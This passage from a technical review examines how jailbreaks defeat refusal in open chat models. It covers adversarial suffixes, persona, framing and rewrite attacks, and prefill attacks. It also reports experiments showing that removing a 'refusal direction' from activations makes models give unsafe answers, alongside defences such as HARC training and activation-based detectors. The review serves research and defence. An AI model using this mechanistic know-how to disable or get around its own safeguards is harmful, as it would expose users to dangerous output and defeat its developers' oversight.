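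A later paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), supports the part of the chain that concerns attention. It locates the suffixes' effect in the few template tokens just before the answer, where the suffix dominates what the attention layers bring in and the request contributes less. This shift was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests. Suppressing it weakened the attack with little harm to the model's usefulness, so the shift seems to be a cause of the jailbreak. But the mediator and common-cause diagrams both predict this result, since restoring attention to the request should also raise the projection.

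### Recognising harm under a suffix

A year before Arditi and colleagues, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, they paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and took the difference in activations for each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

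They then added either a hand-written jailbreak or an adversarial suffix. The model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 65% with the hand-written jailbreak and to 16% with the suffix, but classification accuracy stayed above 90%. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model still recognised the harm and that something else must explain why it complied.

Arditi and colleagues mention the contrast with their own finding. The two groups used different models and suffixes, which might fully explain the difference. But both results could also hold in the same model, because the groups chose their directions by different criteria. Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones, while Arditi and colleagues chose theirs because removing it stops refusal. If a suffix prevents recognised harm from leading to refusal, it will lower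 activity along the refusal direction but may barely change activity along the harmfulness direction.

This is quite likely for suffixes in particular, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change any activation at the request's own tokens. Whatever the model has computed there about the harm is still available, and the suffix can only affect how much of it reaches the tokens that follow. The attention shift in Qwen 1.8B is a change of this kind. A jailbreak that comes before the request or rewrites it, however, could interfere with the recognition of harm itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, mentioned earlier, tests the distinction directly.

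Classification accuracy is also less sensitive than the level of a signal. Suppose harmful instructions score about 10 on some direction and harmless ones about 0, with a spread of 1 either way. If a jailbreak cuts the harmful scores to 3, most of the signal is gone, but a cut-off at 1.5 still sorts nearly every instruction correctly. An accuracy above 90% therefore shows that some recognition of harm survives, but the signal may still have fallen sharply.

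Zou and colleagues also intervened on their direction by strengthening the harmfulness signal on instructions where it was already present. Refusal of harmful instructions under the suffix rose from 16% to 83%, and the model still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%. This is encouraging for defenders, but it doesn't test restoration, because the researchers amplified the signal instead of returning it to its plain-prompt value. They had also found that the signal largely survives the suffix, so amplifying it might compensate for a loss elsewhere in the model.

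*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing under a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor that read the harm representation flagged every harmful prompt under attack and raised no false alarms on harmless ones, but that representation did not stop the model from complying.

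### Comparing 26 types of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) point out in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that testing two jailbreaks on one model provides limited evidence. They assembled 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types include personas, fictional framings, style restrictions, requests split into pieces, translation into Italian and adversarial suffixes. Their main analysis uses four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and they repeated parts of it on three Llama models that resist most of the 26 types. The paper's first version, from 2024, covered 25 types and only the four easier models.

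They computed a direction by difference-in-means, using better-matched prompts than most studies do. ChatGPT rewrote each harmful request into a harmless one that kept most of the wording. They took the activations at the last token of the instruction and called the result a harmfulness vector. The name is a little misleading, because adding the vector to harmless questions made the models refuse them, as the refusal direction does in other papers.

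On a plain harmful request, the cosine similarity with this vector rises steeply towards the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues found that it was lower at that point for every type of successful jailbreak in Vicuna 13B. They saw reductions in the other models too, but these were smaller, and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the fall in similarity did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Two types, one built on fiction and distraction and the other on poetry, lowered the similarity the most but did not have the highest success rates. In Qwen1.5 14B, a persona jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time with one of the smaller falls. If jailbreaks worked only by lowering the similarity, the types that lowered it most should generally succeed most. A threshold could explain part of the mismatch, since lowering the similarity past the point where refusal stops would have no further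 effect. It explains less well why a jailbreak with a smaller fall succeeded almost every time, unless that jailbreak also did something else.

Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens, because the last token might reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. The drops were then smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This fits the idea that recognition of harm partly remains in the body of the prompt, while activity at the end, closer to the decision, drops further.

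*HARC* suggests that the choice of layer matters here too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 but are almost perpendicular by layer 27. *HARC* used the later layer to compare its three attacks, including the rewritten prompts that made the refusal direction more active. From measurements around layer 12 alone, it would be hard to tell whether an attack made the model recognise less harm or refuse less. Ball and colleagues took most of their vectors from the middle layers, so their single harmfulness vector may mix harmfulness with refusal.

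### Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another

In the second half of their paper, Ball and colleagues test an intervention. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the activations with the jailbreak and subtracted the average for the same requests without it to get a jailbreak vector. The vectors for different types were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Activations in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look similar, so the researchers also computed a vector for the unsuccessful Italian translations and one for happiness. Both were markedly less similar to the vectors for the jailbreaks that worked.

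However, the similarity is only partial. The 2024 version plots how each jailbreak changes the activations for each request, and the points cluster by jailbreak type. Even the suffixes form their own cluster, although every request had a different suffix. Each type of jailbreak evidently changes the activations in its own way, in addition to a shared change.

The researchers then took jailbreaks that had worked, 20 for each type in the four main models, so the success rate started at 100%. They subtracted a jailbreak vector from the residual stream at every token, often the vector for a different jailbreak type. The success rate then averaged below 14% for every vector, and for many it was zero. Subtracting random vectors of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Random vectors also tended to make the answers incoherent, while the jailbreak vectors mostly produced plain refusals.

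To see how much of this came from harmfulness, they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded in five of the models. (The paper prints identical averages and standard deviations for the other two in one column, which looks like a copying slip.)

| Model | Whole jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness component subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
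|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The vectors lost about half to three quarters of their advantage over a random vector in four of the five models, and almost none in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central and mostly shared mechanism but not the only one. They add that a single contrast may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so some information about harm could remain in the vectors after the removal.

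The experiment is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it first appears. In every model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the activation towards harmfulness. That is close to an addition test, and addition tests make models refuse harmless requests too. A strong enough push towards refusal could stop a jailbreak whatever made it work. The random vectors rule out general disruption as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out this possibility. The researchers also subtracted a vector of fixed size instead of returning each activation to its plain-prompt value. The side effects were considerable in some models. Qwen1.5 14B, for example, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

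MPT 7B is the most interesting case for the causal question. Its jailbreaks hardly lowered the projection onto the harmfulness direction, and subtracting the jailbreak vectors restored refusal almost as well even without their harmfulness component. Either the measured direction is the wrong one for this model, or its jailbreaks share some other mechanism.

### Successful and failed attempts

Ball and colleagues measured the fall in the projection only on successful jailbreaks. If the projection falls just as much in failed attempts, the fall can't explain why some jailbreaks succeed, so a better comparison includes both.

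Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of adversarial suffixes, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. In each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and recorded whether each suffix also worked on the other 99 requests. The resulting 990,000 combinations per model provide most of the variety that Arditi and colleagues lacked. They split the change a suffix makes to an activation into two parts. The push is the activation's projection onto the refusal direction without the suffix minus its projection with the suffix. The orthogonal shift is the size of the change at right angles to that direction.

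Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. Requests with a lower initial projection were also easier to jailbreak. The orthogonal shift predicted success too, but it was secondary and varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the request it was tried on explained at most 5% of the variation.

This is about the best support that observation alone can give the claim. The results fit a model that refuses when the projection exceeds some level, so a request that starts lower needs a smaller push. They also fit the rival diagrams. If the projection is a readout, a suffix that prevents refusal by another route would still lower the projection, and a more effective suffix would lower it more. Requests with a low starting projection may be those the model has a weaker tendency to refuse, and a weaker tendency could be easier to overcome for reasons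 unrelated to this direction. The orthogonal shift hints that something besides the projection contributes in some models.

An even stronger correlation comes from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which gave Llama-2 models different personas and attacked them with the same method. In the 13B model, the correlation between the projection and the attack's success rate had a magnitude of 0.96 at layer 4, 0.98 at layer 16 and 0.95 at layer 32. The reported p-values match a correlation over just five points, presumably one for each persona, so the figures are less impressive than they look. It is also odd that the correlation is about as strong at layer 4 as at layer 16, because refusal is unlikely to be determined so early in the model. The projection at layer 4 may mostly reflect the persona's wording. In the 7B model, paraphrases of the same persona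 had similar projections at a late layer, which shows that the late result does not depend on exact wording but does not show what the projection represents at layer 4.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests, and recorded which attempts succeeded in five models. They then trained probes, some linear and others small neural networks, to predict success from the activations at the final token of the prompt, without using a refusal direction. On new attempts that used the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% of the time in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

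Next, for each of the ten most successful attack methods, Kirch and colleagues trained a probe on data without that method and then tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes did better on the left-out methods. The researchers take this as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt and that no single direction explains them all.

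Another possible explanation for the probes' failure on new methods is that they learned to recognise the method instead of anything that makes a jailbreak succeed. A probe could score well this way because the methods differed greatly in how often they worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Such a probe would have no basis for judging an unfamiliar method. The probes could also use any part of the activation, so their failure doesn't show that a projection onto a fixed refusal direction would fail as well. Kirch and colleagues say there might be universal features that their probes did not capture.

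The same distinction explains why the jailbreak vectors of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery could transfer between jailbreak types when Kirch and colleagues' probes did not. A probe is trained to predict an outcome and can use any cue that helps, whereas a steering vector only needs to contain something that affects refusal. Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to intervene, shifting middle-layer activations towards or away from predicted jailbreak success. Harmful compliance changed in the expected direction, more reliably with the small neural networks than with the linear probes. This is some evidence that a single direction in activation space does not capture everything that affects compliance.

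### A question format that lowers refusal

Refusal can also fall without an attack. Epifantsev and colleagues studied a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options, then asked Llama-3.1-8B each version ten times. The model refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time, but it almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. A letter choice is much less help than a written answer, so the format changes refusal more than it changes harmful compliance. The comparison is useful because the hazardous content stays nearly constant while the format changes.

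At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the questions that the model mostly refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34. Similarity increased with refusal rate among the open-ended questions but not among the multiple-choice ones. In Qwen3-8B, the differences had the same sign but were very small and were based on only 67 refused questions.

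The researchers also tracked when each model settled on its first word, using the tuned lens, which translates the activations at every layer into word probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. In the open-ended version, the probability of a refusal rose slowly from about layer 11. The gap along the refusal direction at layer 11 therefore appears before the tuned lens shows the model settling on a letter. This counts against the simplest readout explanation but not against the common-cause diagram, because the format could lower the projection and separately start the choice of a letter.

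Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the usual first word of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B.

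The heads are in layers 24 to 31, and later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model is processing the same prompt. Activity along the refusal direction at layer 11 was therefore just as low as before, yet the chance of a refusal rose. This suggests that the low activity at layer 11 was not the only thing preventing refusal. However, the rise is small and may have a simpler explanation. When one word becomes less likely, others must become more likely, and a refusal may have been among the next most likely ways to begin.

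## Tests that separate recognising harm from refusing

When a jailbreak lowers the projection onto the refusal direction, the model may have stopped recognising the harm, or it may still recognise the harm but no longer refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues designed tests to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They used the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last post-instruction token, just before the answer.

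### What the two tokens represent

Zhao and colleagues first gave the models harmful requests with and without the post-instruction tokens. Leaving these tokens out lowered the refusal rate from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed these tokens at the end of the template. The unfamiliar format could also weaken refusal, since developers train chat models with the whole template. The models still refused most requests without the tokens, so refusal does not depend entirely on them.

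To see what the activations represent, the researchers needed prompts for which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered without any jailbreak, and harmless requests that the models refused. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words such as "kill". At each layer and token, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests (μ₁) and for answered harmless requests (μ₂). They then scored each exceptional prompt's activation x by

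s(x) = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₂).

A positive score means x is closer to the refused harmful requests. If activations group by harm, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If activations group by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

In all three models, the average scores at the last token of the request tracked whether the request was harmful. At the last post-instruction token, they tracked whether the model refused, starting in the early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. The researchers also scored several neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where the scores tracked harmfulness for both kinds of exception in every model.

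The exceptions and the ordinary prompts came from different collections. For example, many of the harmful requests that the models answered came from SORRY-Bench, while the refused ones came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. A difference in severity or wording could shift the scores at either token, but it would not easily reverse them between the two tokens, so the reversal is the most convincing part of the result.

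The separation depends on where researchers measure it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.977 between the harm and refusal directions of GPT-OSS when both came from the request token and from overlapping sets of prompts, compared with the 0.16 given earlier.

Sorting prompts by whether the model refused or answered can separate recognising harm from refusing at a single token. *PatchBench* (2026), a study of the side effects of intervening on activations, describes how the defence AdaSteer does this. AdaSteer's rejection direction contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Its harmfulness direction contrasts harmless and harmful prompts that the model answered, so harm varies while behaviour stays fixed. In *AdaSteer* (2025), replacing the harmfulness direction with a reversed rejection direction gave similar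 protection against jailbreaks but made the model less useful, so the two directions are not interchangeable even when both come from the last token.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. The two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

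An addition test of this kind can't show whether the directions have different content. A model might refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or because the intervention has pushed it straight into refusing. The reply inversion task was built so that these two effects lead to different answers:

1. The researchers take a request, such as a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room.
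2. They do not ask the model to carry it out. They ask whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without intervention, the model should reply "No" to harmless requests and "Certainly" to harmful ones.
4. They add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the reply changes.

"No" is the correct verdict on a harmless request, but also a typical way to refuse. Adding a direction should therefore change the reply to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse. The table gives Qwen2's usual replies.

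| Request | No intervention | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | Certainly (direction subtracted) |

If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, adding it would have left the reply at "No", so it evidently does more than that. It also doesn't simply make a model agree, because adding it to ordinary harmless requests can make the model refuse them.

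The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. If this direction also contained some recognised harm, adding it would push the verdict towards "Certainly" and the wording towards "No", and the effect on the wording might be stronger. The researchers also added the refusal direction to every token, including those just before the reply, where it could directly affect the choice of word, whereas they added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm.

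They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they restricted it to the instruction tokens. That failed attempt is arguably better evidence than the main comparison, because both directions were applied before the question and only the harmfulness direction changed the verdict. Even so, later layers may not use a refusal signal at those tokens, whatever else the direction contains.

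A later test, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gave mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. The Llama result did not hold in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that version, the harm direction reversed none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe", so the paper bases its causal claim on Qwen alone.

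### Which signal falls under each type of jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues then measured three types of successful jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, fixed framings placed around the request, and persuasive rewrites. They averaged the score s over all layers at two points, the end of the request and just before the answer. With suffixes and framings, the score before the answer generally turned negative, while the score at the end of the request often stayed high. In those cases, the models had lost the refusal signal but, by this measure, still recognised the harm. With some persuasive rewrites, the score at the end of the request turned negative too.

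The researchers also used the score at the request as a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt as harmful if the score is positive. Its accuracy on successful jailbreaks therefore shows how often the model still recognised the harm.

| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed framing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
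| Persuasive rewrite | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The models nearly always still recognised harm when suffixes were added, but results for the other types varied by model. With framings, both Llama models still recognised harm, but Qwen2 did so in only about half of cases. The last row qualifies the earlier clustering result. Harmful requests that the models answered fell on the harmful side on average, but in Llama-3 and Qwen2 more than 40% of these requests individually did not.

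A low score for persuasive rewrites may not mean the model made a mistake. Rewriting a request can change what it asks for, and some of the rewritten prompts may be milder. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, flagged no more than 18% of them for any of the three models. Zhao and colleagues also count any response without a stock refusal phrase as acceptance, so some of the jailbreaks they counted as successful may have produced harmless answers.

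Suffixes and framings keep the wording of the original request, while persuasive rewrites change it. Recognition might therefore survive the first two because the model still understands the harm, or because the score responds to words that are common in harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on activations often failed on unfamiliar data. One classifier, trained on Gemma 3 4B activations, scored 99.6% on data like its training set but only 29.5% on harmful prompts from HarmBench. Latent Guard also struggled with unfamiliar data, detecting about a third of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat with Llama-3 or Qwen2. But it correctly classified most of the XSTest questions that the models had refused, which is hard to explain if it only detects alarming words.

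Some of these failures may occur because models represent different harms differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the inversion task, Zhao and colleagues subtracted different harmfulness directions from requests in this category. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the reply to "No" in every case, while subtracting the average direction did so in 52% of cases and subtracting the political campaigning direction did so in 32%. Whether a jailbreak appears to leave recognition intact or remove it could therefore depend partly on the category used to measure recognition.

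Further training gives separate evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests. The models then answered new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score measured at the request barely changed. The researchers describe their findings as an existence proof and note that they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

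### Following both directions into the answer

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues extended these measurements to the model's own answer, mainly in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers and benign answers. They subtracted the benign average from the harmful average to get a harmfulness direction for the response, and the harmful average from the refusal average to get a refusal direction.

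When the refusal signal returned during the answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests, the harmfulness signal was also strong. Before the answer began, the rewritten requests had scored lower for harmfulness than harmless prompts, so Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the harm only as it wrote. Requests recast as code produced weaker refusal and harmfulness signals. The comparison uses each group's activity at its peak token, which makes a brief return look strong, but benign answers stayed low even at their peak.

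The rewritten requests succeeded in Llama-3.1 even though they raised the refusal projection, which counts against the claim that jailbreaks work by lowering it. But Chua and colleagues measured this projection at layer 27 of 32, in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues' selection rule excludes. They chose layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions were well separated, not layers where removing the refusal direction stopped refusal. A direction chosen this way may have little effect on the answer, and the projection onto a different refusal direction might have fallen.

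They then trained the models so that harmful prompts would activate both directions. Let p_h be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and p_r the cosine with the refusal direction just before the answer. For each harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p_h) + max(0, 0.5 − p_r).

For example, if p_h is 0.4 and p_r is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. It reaches zero only when both cosines are at least 0.5. On harmless prompts, a second penalty discourages positive values of either cosine. The method also adds similar penalties during the answer, trains the model to write refusals and limits changes to its behaviour on harmless prompts. No term in the formula links the two cosines, although the researchers call this coupling. The cosines rise together because the training raises both on the same prompts.

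A language model rated the harmfulness of the responses, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across four types of attack, the average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5. On three of the attacks, the researchers also measured how much each part of the training contributed.

| Average harmfulness on three attacks | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
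| Original model | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Trained to refuse, with limits on other changes | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, with the penalties on both directions | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama-3.1 and half of it in Qwen2.5. The penalties on the directions seem to add protection, and the full method also made the models less likely than the originals to refuse harmless requests.

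After training, persona prompts and rewritten requests activated both directions about as much as plain harmful requests did. Code prompts stayed close to harmless ones, and their average harmfulness fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5. This fits the idea that the signals cause refusal, since protection was weakest against code prompts, where the signals did not return. But the comparison covers only two types of attack, because the researchers did not report success rates for persona prompts. Chua and colleagues say the training has little to amplify when an activation barely extends along either direction. That explanation seems hard to reconcile with the formula, which penalises such activations more than partly active ones. Perhaps the model represents code prompts as harmless, and training keeps both signals low on harmless prompts.

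Training changes the whole model, so it can't replace a restoration test. A model that has learned to refuse more jailbreaks would show a higher refusal projection on them even if the projection only reflected refusal and didn't cause it. The method also recomputes its directions every 200 steps, so the projections before and after training are measured along slightly different vectors.

### Two steps that can fail

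The simplest account that fits most of these results is that the model recognises harm in the request, this recognition produces a refusal signal near the answer, and the signal leads to refusal. A jailbreak could prevent the recognition or stop it from producing the signal. The projection onto a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal would fall in both cases, just as the two invented jailbreaks with different effects had the same projection of 3.05. If this account is right, separate directions for harmfulness and refusal allow a better test.

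| What the jailbreak disrupts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Result of restoring harmfulness to its plain-prompt value | Result of restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | Falls | Falls | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
| The link from recognition to refusal | Unchanged | Falls | No effect, since it never fell | Refusal returns |

Restoring the refusal signal can show that a jailbreak works through that signal, but not whether the step that failed was recognising harm or refusing. Persuasive rewrites may often belong in the first row and suffixes in the second. Code prompts lowered both the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1, which fits the first row but would also fit a jailbreak that disrupts both steps. The rewritten requests that raised the refusal signal fit neither row.

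The right defence depends on why a model fails to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that if the model no longer recognises harm, it needs more or better safety data, while if it recognises harm but doesn't refuse, the repair should target how it uses that recognition. Refusal rates alone can't show which fix a model needs.

Strengthening the harmfulness signal beyond its plain-prompt value also doesn't reliably show which step failed, because a stronger signal might cause refusal even when the link between recognising harm and refusing is weakened. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* added a harm direction during prefill attacks, where the harm was still readable. Refusal rose by 34 percentage points more than with a random vector of the same length in one model, and 17 points more in another.

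## Removing and adding the direction on ordinary prompts

The main evidence that the refusal direction affects refusal comes from the removal and addition tests of Arditi and colleagues. They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the results do not depend on one training method.

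### The two experiments

Each model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first normally and then with the direction removed. It also answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, with and without the direction added.

The researchers scored refusal and safety separately. The refusal score counts any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. It doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are harmful or coherent. For the safety score, the researchers used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, to label each answer safe or unsafe. A rambling answer with no stock phrase would count as a non-refusal, but Llama Guard 2 would probably label it safe.

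Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse fewer harmful requests and give unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model may have treated the question as harmful, or it may have started a refusal and then given the usual reason for one.

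The researchers also ran standard tests of ability, because the loss of refusal would mean little if removing the direction simply damaged the models. Llama-3 70B lost 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most other changes were similarly small. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on it. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so weaker refusal may have caused the drop.

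The addition test lacks a second score of this kind, because a response about yoga is safe whether or not the model refuses. If a model opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, as Qwen3-1.7B often did in Kazei's experiments, the test would count that as a refusal. Later addition tests that used a trained classifier instead of stock phrases also found very high refusal rates, so such miscounts probably don't explain much of the result.

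### How far "necessary and sufficient" holds

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results include an exception to "necessary" in the strict sense that a model never refuses without it. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of 159 HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but to only 23% with the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Llama-2 13B, the figures were 61% and 7%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models, and further analysis suggested that the content of the guidelines was not the whole explanation. Some other process in the Llama-2 models can apparently sustain refusal without the direction.

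*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a refusal direction in varying amounts. In ordinary conversation, refusal often persisted across the whole usable range. When the same requests went through a software tool, refusal broke down at smaller amounts. Refusal therefore depends on the direction in many settings, but the degree varies with the model and the context.

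The claim that the direction is "sufficient" for refusal holds up better, but it is weaker than it sounds because adding many other directions also increases refusal. Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 category directions to three models. Their test set had 200 prompts, divided equally among harmful prompts the model refused, harmful prompts it answered, harmless prompts it refused and harmless prompts it answered. The refusal rate before any intervention was therefore 50% for both harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma-2 9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92%. Most of the directions had similar effects in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, although the one for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

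Because these directions overlap, adding one also moves the activation along the others. A direction taken from refusals of vague requests could therefore produce refusals through a component it shares with the safety direction. Joad and colleagues found evidence of shared structure in sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and a larger set appeared only with particular styles or subjects.

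Removal gave less uniform results. The table shows how many of the initially refused prompts a model no longer refused after the researchers removed one direction.

| Prompts used to find the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
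| A mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first row is surprising, given how well removal worked for Arditi and colleagues. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while refusal rates of about 30% to 50% remained for incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests. This is hard to reconcile with the first row unless most of the prompts behind the table were of other kinds. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each type, so some directions may be imprecise.

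The last row supports the single-direction account more than the paper's title, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, might suggest. This result also comes from removing one direction, which controlled most refusals of every kind. The researchers conclude that different refusals share a large common component, but that it does not fully account for them. They say their interventions test "representational relevance" and do not establish causal mediation, a sensible limit even for ordinary prompts.

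### Several directions and a cone

Difference-in-means gives one vector for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other vectors at the same place would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used numerical optimisation to search for directions that made a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, with little effect on its other answers. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, these directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means or better. They also had smaller side effects, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average.

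The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A region of this kind, which they call a concept cone, contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ zero or positive and at least one above zero,

where b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. With two such vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and the direction halfway between them is 45 degrees from each. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of one vector could cancel the effect of another.

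They sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing them. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models. A model with a longer residual stream vector may have room for more directions that control refusal.

A cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other, because later layers combine information from the whole activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, activity along the other fell in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer,

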